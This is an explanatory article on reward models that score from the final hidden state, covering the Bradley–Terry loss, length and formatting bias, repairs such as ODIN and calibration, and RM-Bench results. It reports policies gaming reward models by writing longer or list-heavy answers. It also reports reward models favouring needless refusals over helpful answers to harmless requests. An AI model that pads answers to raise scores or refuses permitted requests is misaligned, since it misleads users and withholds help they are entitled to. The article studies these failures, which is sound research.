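# Reward models that score from the final hidden state: surface style, safety and the evidence

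## How a reward model turns a response into one score

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a piece of text, usually a chatbot's response to a user's prompt. Developers train it on judgements, by people or by another AI system, about which of two responses is better, and then use its scores in place of those judgements. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two common uses: ranking several candidate responses to keep the best, and fine-tuning a language model so that its responses score higher.

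Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs a single number. In the most common design, this layer reads one vector, the network's internal state at the last token of the response. Anything the network has computed about the response (whether the advice is dangerous, whether the sum is right, how long the text is) can affect the score only through that vector.

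Surface features are properties of form, such as length, lists, bold type and a confident tone, that can change while the content stays the same. The worry about this design is that the score tracks surface features more closely than safety or correctness. A chatbot trained to raise such a score would learn to write longer, more confident answers, but might not become safer or more accurate. Judging whether the worry is justified requires some knowledge of the training data, the training loss and the arithmetic that produces the score.

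### Preference pairs and reinforcement learning

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair has two responses to the same prompt, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. The labels don't record why one response was preferred.

Reward models became widely known through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. Second, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of another 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 preference pairs per prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these pairs. Third, the language model being trained, called the policy, wrote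 responses to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores. A penalty limited how far the policy drifted from the fine-tuned model of the first step, because a policy that optimises a learned score too hard starts to exploit the score's errors.

Human preference labels are noisy. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on some of the labellers' preferences predicted those labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy and other labellers' choices with 69.6%. Random disagreement tends to average out over many pairs, but a taste that most labellers share or an instruction that they all follow does not. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness while collecting training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final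 evaluations. A reward model that learned the training labels perfectly would have learned that priority too. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) acknowledges that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of its labellers and of the researchers who instruct them, with no guarantee that any broader group shares those preferences.

### From text to a score

A tokeniser first splits the prompt and the response into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adds a special end token. The network turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, an operation called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's vector. Chatbots use causal attention, which limits this information to the token itself and the tokens before it. The last layer's vector at the end token is the final hidden state, h. In Llama-3.2-1B,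 a small model from Meta, h consists of 2,048 numbers.

A scalar head then maps h to the score:

r = w·h + b

Here w is a vector with as many entries as h, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies each entry in h by the matching entry in w and adds up the results. We can picture w as a direction in the space of hidden states, called the reward direction. Moving h in this direction raises the score. Moving h at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged, so h may encode very clearly that a response is harmful without affecting the score, if that encoding lies at right angles to w.

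Implementations of this standard form differ in the head they use and in how much of the network they train. *CRISP* (2026), a work on reward models for cultural propriety, attaches a randomly initialised linear head to Qwen3 models and trains both the head and the whole network. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, keeps the Llama-3.2-1B network frozen and trains only a two-layer head of about one million parameters. Whether the network is frozen or trained greatly affects what the score comes to depend on.

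Causal attention explains the choice of the end token. Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so only the last token has access to the entire prompt and response. According to *You Only Judge Once* (2026), the last token therefore gathers information from the entire response, which makes additional pooling unnecessary. Pooling is any rule for combining the hidden states of several tokens, and alternatives to the end token exist. Attention allows the end token to collect evidence of a dangerous instruction 400 tokens earlier, but whether it does so depends on training.

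Training also determines whether scores at earlier positions are useful. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, points out that the standard loss uses only the output at the final token. He trained standard reward models from seven base models. At the end of the response, they picked the preferred one with 84% to 94% accuracy. When he read the same head halfway through each response, accuracy was between 48% and 60%, close to guessing. Adding two loss terms that tie intermediate scores to the final one raised accuracy at the halfway point to between 58% and 89%, and hardly changed accuracy at the end. The first halves therefore did hold evidence about which response was preferred, and a head that gives noise at some position may not have been trained there.

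Software can also read the wrong token. Graphics processors handle responses in batches, and all sequences in a batch must have the same length, so the software fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens and then has to find the last real token. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, gives sample code that uses the number of real tokens as the position of the last one. For a text of 40 tokens padded to 100, the code reads position 40, which is the end token if the padding follows the text, but a padding token with a meaningless score if the padding comes first. Other code looks for the first padding token and reads the token before it. If the model uses the same token for padding and for the end of a text, as many do, this code mistakes the true end token for padding and reads the token before it.

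Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* examines a fault reported in RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models. A user had found that one model's agreement with a set of preference labels changed with the batch size, from 42.9% for batches of one to 47.6% for two and 48.0% for three. The investigation found several sources of variation, including rounding errors. In one other reward model, the tokeniser had cut off the right-hand end of long texts, removing the end token. The developers turned truncation off and moved the padding to the left, which suits the software library they were using. When they reran the reported case, agreement ranged from 43.1% to 47.7% over two batch sizes without these changes, and from 46.5% to 47.9% over five batch sizes with them. Such faults matter for the evidence on final hidden states because a score read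 from the wrong token can look like a loss of information in the network.

### The Bradley–Terry loss and its gradient

Training needs a rule that connects scores to preference pairs. The usual one comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j to p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). As Lambert shows, writing each strength as e raised to a score r turns this into

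P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(Δ), with Δ = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley–Terry loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of this probability:

L = −log σ(Δ)

The loss is log 2, about 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and it falls towards zero as the chosen response's score rises above the other's. The formula uses only the difference Δ, also called the margin, so the constant b cancels and a score has no meaning on its own. If two responses to the same prompt score 2 and 1, the model rates the first as better, but its score of 2 doesn't show that it is good.

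Gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting the parameters in small steps. Let d = h(chosen) − h(rejected) be the difference between the two final hidden states, so that Δ = w·d. The gradient of the loss with respect to the reward direction is then

−(1 − σ(Δ)) d

and each step moves w by a small multiple of (1 − σ(Δ)) d. The factor 1 − σ(Δ) measures the error. It is 0.88 when the model ranks the pair wrongly by a margin of 2, 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.12 when the ranking is right by 2, and 0.007 when it is right by 5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as a form of automatic attention to hard examples, with the largest gradients for pairs with similar scores. That is slightly off, since pairs that the model ranks wrongly get larger factors still, but the fading of the gradient with growing confidence is real and has consequences below.

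The vector d sets the direction of the step and includes every difference between the two hidden states. If training starts from w = 0, all the error factors are 0.5, and the first step over the whole dataset moves w along the average of d. Any property that is stronger on average in the chosen responses then gets a positive weight. This includes safety if labellers preferred safe responses, length if the preferred responses happened to be longer, and bullet points if they happened to use more of them. The loss has no term for the reason behind a preference, so it favours any property that predicts the label.

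A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but does not reflect quality. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, note that researchers use "spurious" and "shortcut" largely as synonyms, though "spurious" points to a badly constructed dataset and "shortcut" to features that a model picks up easily. They separate two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label. Availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input, for example because it is large in scale or appears in many places. A network can rely on a highly available feature over a more predictive one. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured higher availability for shortcuts that correlated more strongly with the true label, so the two properties are not fully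 independent.

The size of d plays a similar part in reward models. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) observe in *When Distance Distracts* that the length of the scalar head's gradient equals the error factor times the distance between the two hidden states. A pair whose hidden states are far apart therefore produces a larger update than a pair that differs in one wrong line of code, even when the model is equally wrong about both. On RewardBench, the hidden states were closest together in reasoning pairs, which had the smallest gradients, and much further apart in safety and chat pairs. When Xie and colleagues divided each pair's loss by its distance, accuracy on reasoning rose by 3 to 8 percentage points in all four of their settings. Accuracy on safety stayed the same or changed by at most 2.5 points, falling in one setting. The result shows that the distance between hidden states affects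 what a reward model learns, but not whether the large distances in safety pairs come from content or from form, since a refusal and a compliant answer differ in both.

### A worked example with safety and length

A small example shows how much differences in scale alone can skew the score. Suppose that h has only two coordinates. The first is +1 for a safe response and −1 for an unsafe one. The second is +3 for a long response and −3 for a short one. In every training pair, the chosen response is safe and long, and the rejected response is unsafe and short. The labels are all correct, and either coordinate alone predicts them perfectly.

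The difference d is (2, 6) for every pair. Gradient descent starts at w = 0 and every step moves w along d, so w is always a multiple a of (1, 3).

| Feature | Chosen | Rejected | Difference | Weight | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | +1 | −1 | 2 | a | 2a |
| Length | +3 | −3 | 6 | 3a | 18a |

Length contributes 18 of the 20 parts of the margin, or nine tenths. The factor of three applies twice, because the larger scale increases both length's weight and the difference that the weight multiplies. Contributions therefore grow with the square of the scale. A feature would contribute four fifths of the margin at double scale and half at equal scale.

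At a = 0.25, the model fits the training data well, with a margin of 5 and a loss below 0.01. But it can misrank a pair in which the features disagree. A short safe answer with the hidden state (1, −3) scores 0.25 − 2.25 = −2, while a long unsafe answer with (−1, 3) scores +2. The model therefore assigns a 98% probability to the unsafe answer being the better one.

Longer training does not help. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent on this type of loss converges to the direction that separates the data with the widest margin for a given size of w, which here is (1, 3). They also note that the choice of optimiser matters. Adam, which most developers of language models use in some variant, divides the step for each coordinate by the typical size of that coordinate's gradient. In the example, the weights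 would then grow equally and length would account for three quarters of the margin instead of nine tenths, but the short safe answer would still score lower.

Better data would help more. If the training set also contains pairs in which a short safe response beats a long unsafe one, no head that relies mainly on length can rank all pairs correctly. With only these two coordinates, the widest-margin solution then uses safety alone, although gradient descent approaches it slowly. Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, so a head can still rely on length for most pairs and use other coordinates to fit the exceptions. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 coordinates. One coordinate always equalled the label. Another was ten times as large and agreed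 with the label 90% of the time. The rest were random noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on a test set in which the large coordinate usually disagreed with the label. It had used the large coordinate for most examples and memorised the noise in the exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens when there are few exceptions, many noise coordinates and a large enough shortcut. Their result is directly relevant to a scalar head over fixed features, because its Bradley–Terry loss is logistic regression on the differences d.

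Hermann and colleagues, by contrast, found that linear models had almost no preference for larger-scale features. The two findings are compatible. In Hermann and colleagues' synthetic data, the two features made errors on different examples, so the data determined how much weight each should get. A linear model can then offset a feature's larger scale by giving it a smaller weight. In the worked example, the two features always agree, so the data don't determine how to divide the weight between them, and the division depends on scale instead.

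### When the whole network is trained

Length's nine-tenths share of the margin holds for a linear head on fixed features, which is close to the set-up of *OR Else*, where the network is frozen. Most reward models, including *CRISP*, also train the layers below the head, so the coordinates of h and their scales change during training. For each pair, gradient descent alters the network so that the chosen response's hidden state moves in the direction of w and the rejected one's moves in the opposite direction. This could increase the scale of safety in h until it matches that of length, which would divide the margin equally. It could also double the scale of length, which would raise length's share to 97%. Both changes lower the loss, so length's share can no longer be calculated exactly from the example.

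Two lines of theory suggest that the imbalance often survives or grows. Hermann and colleagues found that a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation was enough to create a bias towards the more available feature, and that deeper networks were more biased. In some of their tests, the network relied more on a feature that was right 85% of the time than on one that was right 90% of the time, because the first had 64 times the scale. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a mechanism. Once a network classifies an example correctly using one strong feature, the error factor for that example shrinks, which weakens the signal for learning any other feature. In the worked example, the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.007 by the time the margin reaches 5, so the signal for learning about safety is about 75 times weaker while safety still contributes only a tenth of the margin.

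How far these results carry over to reward models is uncertain. Hermann and colleagues worked with synthetic vectors and image classifiers, and the proofs in *Gradient Starvation* concern a simplified, linearised network. A reward model starts from a language model that was trained on a large part of the internet and may already represent harmful content prominently. Only measurements on actual reward models can show whether length or safety has the larger scale at the start, and how training changes the ratio.

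### Three candidate causes

If a reward model scores a long unsafe answer higher than a short safe one, the problem may be in the labels, the loss or the readout, and each needs a different fix.

| Candidate cause | What has gone wrong | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Annotators preferred the style itself, so the training pairs teach it | Among pairs with equally good content, the longer or better formatted response wins clearly more than half the time |
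| Loss | The labels are right, but style also predicts them, and training gives it too much weight | A probe finds safety in h, and refitting the head on pairs matched for style corrects the ranking |
| Readout | The network represents the harmful content somewhere, but little of it reaches the last layer at the end token | A probe fails on h and succeeds on other tokens or earlier layers of the same model |

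A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to hidden states to test what they encode. Huo and colleagues applied probes to the final hidden states of many reward models. They froze each model, trained a linear classifier on h with about 12,000 responses labelled harmful or harmless, and tested it on 1,000 more. For FsfairX-LLaMA-3-RM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, the classifier was right 83.2% of the time. Much of the information is therefore in h for the head to use, so h alone is unlikely to explain a wrong safety score from that model. For UltraRM-13B and RM-Gemma-2B, the accuracy was 54.5%, little better than chance. That result is equally consistent with a readout failure and with a network that does not represent the distinction anywhere. Telling the two apart would require probing other tokens and layers.

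Information that a probe finds in h may not affect the score, and a linear probe may miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. If the whole network is trained and length alone is enough to minimize the loss, h may also lose information about safety. This problem with the loss can then look like a problem with the readout. Comparing h before and after reward training would help distinguish the two.

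All of these tests assume that a preference for style is an error, which is not always true. Ouyang and colleagues mention an instruction that asks for an answer in two paragraphs or less, so length is part of what that user wanted. Huo and colleagues treat verbosity as a separate dimension of preference. In their opening example, a reward model gives 1.23 to a short, accurate answer about mitochondria and −0.92 to a longer one that is less accurate and full of unnecessary detail. People would agree with this ranking, but we can't tell from the two scores whether the model responded to accuracy, brevity or both. Finding out requires changing a response's form while keeping its content fixed, or the reverse.

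## Length bias in the first chat reward models

Chatbots tend to write longer answers after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers reported this repeatedly from 2020 onwards and mostly dismissed it as a side effect of the optimisation algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced most of the increase in length to the reward models.

They trained reward models and policies from Meta's language model Llama-7B on three sets of preference pairs. WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, labeled by people. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from technical StackExchange forums, with the more upvoted answer in each pair treated as the chosen one. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies and no human labels. A language model wrote both replies in each pair from different prompts. For example, the prompt for the rejected reply might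 ask for an unhelpful answer.

### How much of the reward came from length

To separate gains in reward from gains in length, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average score in each bucket before and after reinforcement learning. The weighted average of these differences is the gain that length does not explain:

non-length gain = Σ (n_k / n) × (R_after,k − R_before,k)

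Here n_k is the number of responses in bucket k, n is the total number, and R is the average score in the bucket. On WebGPT, the total gain was 0.82 and the non-length gain was 0.02.

| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Pairs in which the longer response is chosen | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 55.7% | 0.72 |
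| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63.1% | 0.67 |

On WebGPT and Stack, few responses had similar lengths before and after training, so few could be compared within the same length bucket. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty on drift from the starting model. The non-length shares were then 15%, 57% and 19%. Stack may have the highest share because its starting answers were already close to the length limit, which left little to gain from writing more.

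They then removed the learned reward model altogether and rewarded length alone:

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" compares policies trained on a learned reward model with policies trained on a reward that depends only on response length. The length reward peaks at a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared each policy's responses with those of the starting model. Policies trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, while those trained on the learned reward won 58%, 58% and 63%.

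The simulated annotators may favour long answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, it won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer than those of the length-trained policies. Removing the penalty on drift also made the length-trained policies write longer answers and win less often on both datasets. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty blocks repetitive padding, so the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

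The learned reward models captured something besides length. They ranked 61.5%, 70% and 80% of test pairs correctly, 6 to 17 percentage points better than always choosing the longer response. The policies mostly improved little on that part of the score. The direction of the bias also depended on the objective. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and reinforcement learning with it did not lengthen the answers. A short refusal is often the harmless choice, so a model trained on such labels would not score a long unsafe answer above a short safe one, as in the worked example above, though it could make other errors.

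### From a slight lean to a large one

The labels favour longer answers only slightly, but the scores correlate strongly with length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the margin of every training pair over several epochs. Most margins stayed near zero, so the models learned little from most pairs. Where the margin was large, the longer response nearly always had the higher score. This was also true of most pairs that the model confidently ranked wrongly. These results fit the earlier account of shortcuts, since length is very easy to extract.

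Optimising a policy against a reward model increases the length bias further. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones, but after reinforcement learning the policy's summaries were about twice as long as before. Copying from the posts increased similarly. In a separate experiment, a reward for factual consistency made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

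The result for lists is harder to attribute to the labels. In a dataset of helpful dialogues, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses had a list format, so there was no overall preference for lists that the reward models could have learned. After training, roughly 50% of the policy's responses had one. Eisenstein and colleagues propose that the policy moves to kinds of text that the preference data hardly cover, where the reward models extrapolate badly.

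They also tested averaging the scores of five reward models, each pretrained with a different random seed. This ensemble improved the policies. When it chose among sampled summaries, its choices beat the starting model's summaries in 90% of comparisons, against 85.3% for a single reward model's choices. But summaries still doubled in length and lists still became more common, because all five models made the same errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel and the policy converges to the one that suits the average reward, including any bias that the members share.

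### Balancing the training pairs

The simplest fix is to balance the preference data so that length alone no longer predicts the label. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in length between the chosen and the rejected response, in steps of 10 tokens. For example, if pairs whose chosen response was 20 tokens longer outnumbered pairs whose chosen response was 20 tokens shorter, they discarded pairs from the larger group until the two groups were the same size.

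Balancing worked best on Stack, where the correlation between score and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, though accuracy also fell, from 70% to 61.9%. The policy trained with this reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model's 203, and still won 57% of comparisons with the standard policy. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but left accuracy at 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62, so an imbalance between longer and shorter winners can't be the main cause of the correlation in that dataset.

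Some loss of accuracy is inevitable, because the preferred answers in the test pairs still tend to be longer and a model that ignores length loses an easy clue. Balancing also shrinks the training set. Singhal and colleagues tried a milder change to the data, adding pairs in which an answer to the right question is preferred to an answer to a different question. Accuracy then stayed level or rose slightly on all three datasets, and the correlations with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43.

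### Two heads on one hidden state

Another approach keeps all the data and gives length its own output. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) proposed separating length-related features from the rest and feeding the two sets to different parts of the model. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this with two linear heads on the same final hidden state, a quality head r_Q and a length head r_L. Training combines three losses.

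1. The Bradley–Terry loss applies to the sum r_Q + r_L, so the two heads together have to predict the label.
2. A length loss, |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length), pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards 0 and the length head's towards 1. Here ρ is the Pearson correlation over a batch of responses.
3. An orthogonality loss, |w_Q · w_L|, pushes the two heads' weight vectors towards a right angle.

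Training could reduce the second and third losses simply by shrinking w_Q to zero, so ODIN normalises the weights. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses r_Q alone as the reward.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested ODIN with Vicuna-7B, an early open chatbot model, on human-written and human-ranked conversations. The rank correlation of score with length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. A score computed from a single vector at the end of the text can therefore have almost no overall correlation with length and still be nearly as accurate. This is evidence against the idea that scoring from that vector caused the length bias in this model.

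ODIN reduced length bias less than the near-zero correlation suggests. When the longer response was the chosen one, accuracy fell from 86.8% with the standard model to 82.4% with ODIN. When the shorter one was chosen, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, which is still worse than guessing. Since the longer response is the chosen one in 66% of the test pairs, these figures imply that the standard model picked the longer response in about 78% of pairs and ODIN in about 73%. The correlation can still be near zero because it pools responses to different prompts, whereas a preference compares two responses to the same prompt.

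The policies improved more clearly. Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared policies whose answers had similar average lengths, so that neither policy could win by writing more. Eight college students preferred answers from the ODIN policies to answers from policies trained with a standard reward model and a length penalty, though the rating guideline listed brevity among its criteria.

### Subtracting length from finished scores

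Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, left the reward model untouched and corrected its scores afterwards. They assume that each score is the sum of a calibrated reward and a bias that depends only on length:

r(x) = r*(x) + b(|x|)

where |x| is the number of characters. To estimate b, they collect scored responses and fit a smooth curve m that gives the typical score at each length. The method, locally weighted regression, fits a separate line around each length and gives nearby points more weight. The corrected margin between two responses is

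Δ* = r(x₁) − r(x₂) − [m(|x₁|) − m(|x₂|)]

Suppose a response of 2,000 characters scores 1.8 and one of 500 characters scores 0.9. If typical scores at these lengths are 1.4 and 0.2, the curve predicts a margin of 1.2 from length alone. The actual margin is 0.9, so the corrected margin is −0.3 and the short response ranks higher.

Huang and colleagues applied the correction to 33 reward models on RewardBench. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. The best variant, which first subtracts a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character, raised RewardBench scores by 3.11 points on average, and no model fell by more than about one point. The correction uses only the rewards and the lengths, so the information it needed to rank more pairs correctly was already in the rewards. In those pairs, the reward reflected the relevant content, but the effect of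 length outweighed it.

The corrected scores also worked better for training. Huang and colleagues used them to choose the best and worst of five responses to each of about 60,000 instructions, then trained two chatbots on the resulting pairs. The length-adjusted win rate was about 9.5 points higher for Llama-3-8B and about 7 points higher for Gemma-2-9B than with uncorrected scores.

The method depends on the strong assumption that, for any two lengths, the true difference in quality between responses of those lengths averages zero. If longer responses really are better on average in some dataset, m includes that advantage and the correction removes it.

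### What the repairs cost

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) tested balancing and ODIN on WebGPT with Vicuna-7B. Both methods lowered accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on pairs where annotators had chosen the longer answer.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Failures, longer answer chosen | Failures, shorter answer chosen | Picks the longer answer (calculated) |
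|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% | 73% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% | 48% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% | 48% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% | 59% |

The last column combines the failure rates with Singhal and colleagues' finding that annotators chose the longer answer in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs. The standard model exaggerates the annotators' preference for longer answers, while balancing and ODIN remove that preference.

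Bu and colleagues call the two groups of pairs length-sensitive and length-neutral queries, but they sorted the pairs by whether the longer answer won, not by the question. Any model that stops choosing longer answers will do worse on pairs where the longer answer won and better on the others, so the doubled failure rate is partly a result of the grouping. The drop in overall accuracy is better evidence that the repair does harm, although this also depends on the annotators being right. If the annotators overrated long answers, a good repair should agree with them less often.

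With balanced data, the trained policy's answers shrank to 125 tokens, from 198 for the starting model. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, preferred the standard policy's answers to these by 45% to 25%, and to those of ODIN's policy by 31% to 28%. GPT-4o may also favour longer answers, and these comparisons, unlike those of Chen, Zhu and colleagues, did not match the answers for length.

Bu and colleagues' own repair keeps the length head and adds a third head that reads the prompt and sets the weight g for length:

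r = r_Q + g(prompt) × r_L

This adaptive model had the highest accuracy in the main test, and its policy beat the standard model's by 37% to 28%. In four further tests with other datasets or base models, it was always more accurate than balancing and ODIN but more accurate than the standard model only once. Overall, adapting to the prompt recovers most of the accuracy that balancing and ODIN lose.

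### When a longer answer is a better answer

Length is a legitimate sign of quality when the extra words add something the user wants. Explaining something to a five-year-old may take examples and several steps, while explaining what makes garlic taste hot takes a sentence or two. Preference pairs rarely show whether the extra length was useful, because the longer answer usually differs in content as well.

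Later work tries to separate length from content. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* describes training a reward model on constructed pairs, some with similar content at different lengths and others with different content at similar lengths. A model that handles both kinds correctly should raise its score for added information and leave it unchanged for padding. For evaluation, *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answers with reference answers from the same length interval.

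Suppressing length can also cause new errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found that a length penalty made one policy's answers shorter but also more overconfident and less accurate. The bias no longer always favours long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models and found that an older one still rewarded verbosity, while several newer ones penalised it even in correct answers.

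## Formatting against content in RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests formatting as well as length by varying style and content separately. For each prompt, it contains correct and incorrect responses, each written in three styles.

### How the benchmark works

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, and what counts as the better response depends on the domain.

| Domain | Prompts | Chosen response | Rejected response |
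|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | Factually correct answer | The same answer with an error inserted |
| Mathematics | 529 | Correct solution | Incorrect solution |
| Code | 228 | Program that passes its tests | Program that fails them |
| Safety, harmful request | 284 | Refusal | Harmful answer |
| Safety, harmless request that sounds alarming | 157 | Helpful answer | Needless refusal |

GPT-4o wrote all the responses except the harmful answers, which came from a version of Llama-3.1-8B without safety training. By default, GPT-4o writes detailed answers in Markdown, a markup for headings, lists and bold type. Liu and colleagues had it remove the Markdown to produce a detailed plain-text version, then summarise that text into a concise one. In chat, the chosen responses average 423 tokens in Markdown, 351 in detailed plain text and 40 in the concise style. In code, the averages are 664, 628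 and 503, so length differs much less between styles.

Three chosen and three rejected responses give nine comparisons per prompt and 11,943 in total. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a work on removing bias from reward models, ranks the styles from lowest to highest as concise, detailed and Markdown, and uses that ranking to sort the comparisons into three conditions. The chosen response has the higher-ranked style in the easy condition, the same style as the rejected response in the normal condition, and the lower-ranked style in the hard condition.

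One of the chat prompts asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The chosen responses correctly say the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the rejected ones say it illustrates entanglement. Suppose a reward model adds 0.7 for the correct term, 1 for detail and another 0.5 for Markdown. The nine comparisons then have the following margins, with each response's score in brackets.

| | Rejected, concise (0) | Rejected, detailed (1.0) | Rejected, Markdown (1.5) |
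|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen, concise (0.7)** | Normal: +0.7 | Hard: −0.3 | Hard: −0.8 |
| **Chosen, detailed (1.7)** | Easy: +1.7 | Normal: +0.7 | Hard: +0.2 |
| **Chosen, Markdown (2.2)** | Easy: +2.2 | Easy: +1.2 | Normal: +0.7 |

This model gets every easy and normal comparison right but only one of the three hard ones. Its 78% average doesn't show this gap between easy and hard comparisons. A model that ignored style would have a margin of +0.7 in all nine comparisons, while one that ignored correctness would get 100% of the easy comparisons right, about 50% of the normal ones and 0% of the hard ones.

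Real scores can be even more lopsided. URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer about the cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with the wrong term. The factual error lowered the score by 0.01, but ending the wrong sentence with a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised it by 0.19, to 4.66.

### The original results

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The best on average was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters. It scored 89.0% in the easy condition, 74.7% in the normal one and 46.6% in the hard one, which is below chance. Results varied widely by domain.

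| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| Mathematics | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% |
| Code | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% |
| Safety, should answer | 96.4% | 93.4% | 89.6% |
| Safety, should refuse | 98.9% | 98.8% | 97.2% |

The last row directly tests the worry about safety. Its hard condition pairs a refusal with a harmful answer that is more detailed or better formatted, and the model preferred the refusal 97.2% of the time. In the other three domains, the model favored style over correctness, and its hard accuracy averaged 31%.

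Other scalar models were also fairly robust on harmful requests, with hard accuracies of 93.0% for FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, 92.3% for InternLM2-7B-Reward and 81.5% for Eurus-RM-7B. They did worse on harmless requests that sound alarming, with 57.5%, 49.0% and 66.7% respectively. They often scored a long, needless refusal above a short, helpful answer. High accuracy on harmful requests may therefore partly reflect high scores for the wording of refusals, which RM-Bench does not vary separately from safety.

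RM-Bench records only scores, but comparing its conditions gives some evidence about causes. In chat, the Skywork model ranked 80% of pairs correctly when the styles matched, so information about the factual errors must have reached the score through the single token the model reads in most of these pairs. In the hard condition, style outweighed that information. On code, the model's accuracy in the normal condition was 56.9%, which is close to guessing. The network may not have detected the bugs, or it may have detected them without passing that information to the end token.

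### One base model and four datasets

Four of the tested reward models started from the same base model, Tülu 2 13B, and each was trained on 60,000 preference pairs from a different dataset. Their results on harmful requests ranged from good to very poor.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | 89.2% | 90.1% | 88.3% |
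| Nectar | 95.5% | 88.2% | 70.0% |
| StackExchange | 86.2% | 49.2% | 16.6% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 87.1% | 45.5% | 8.3% |

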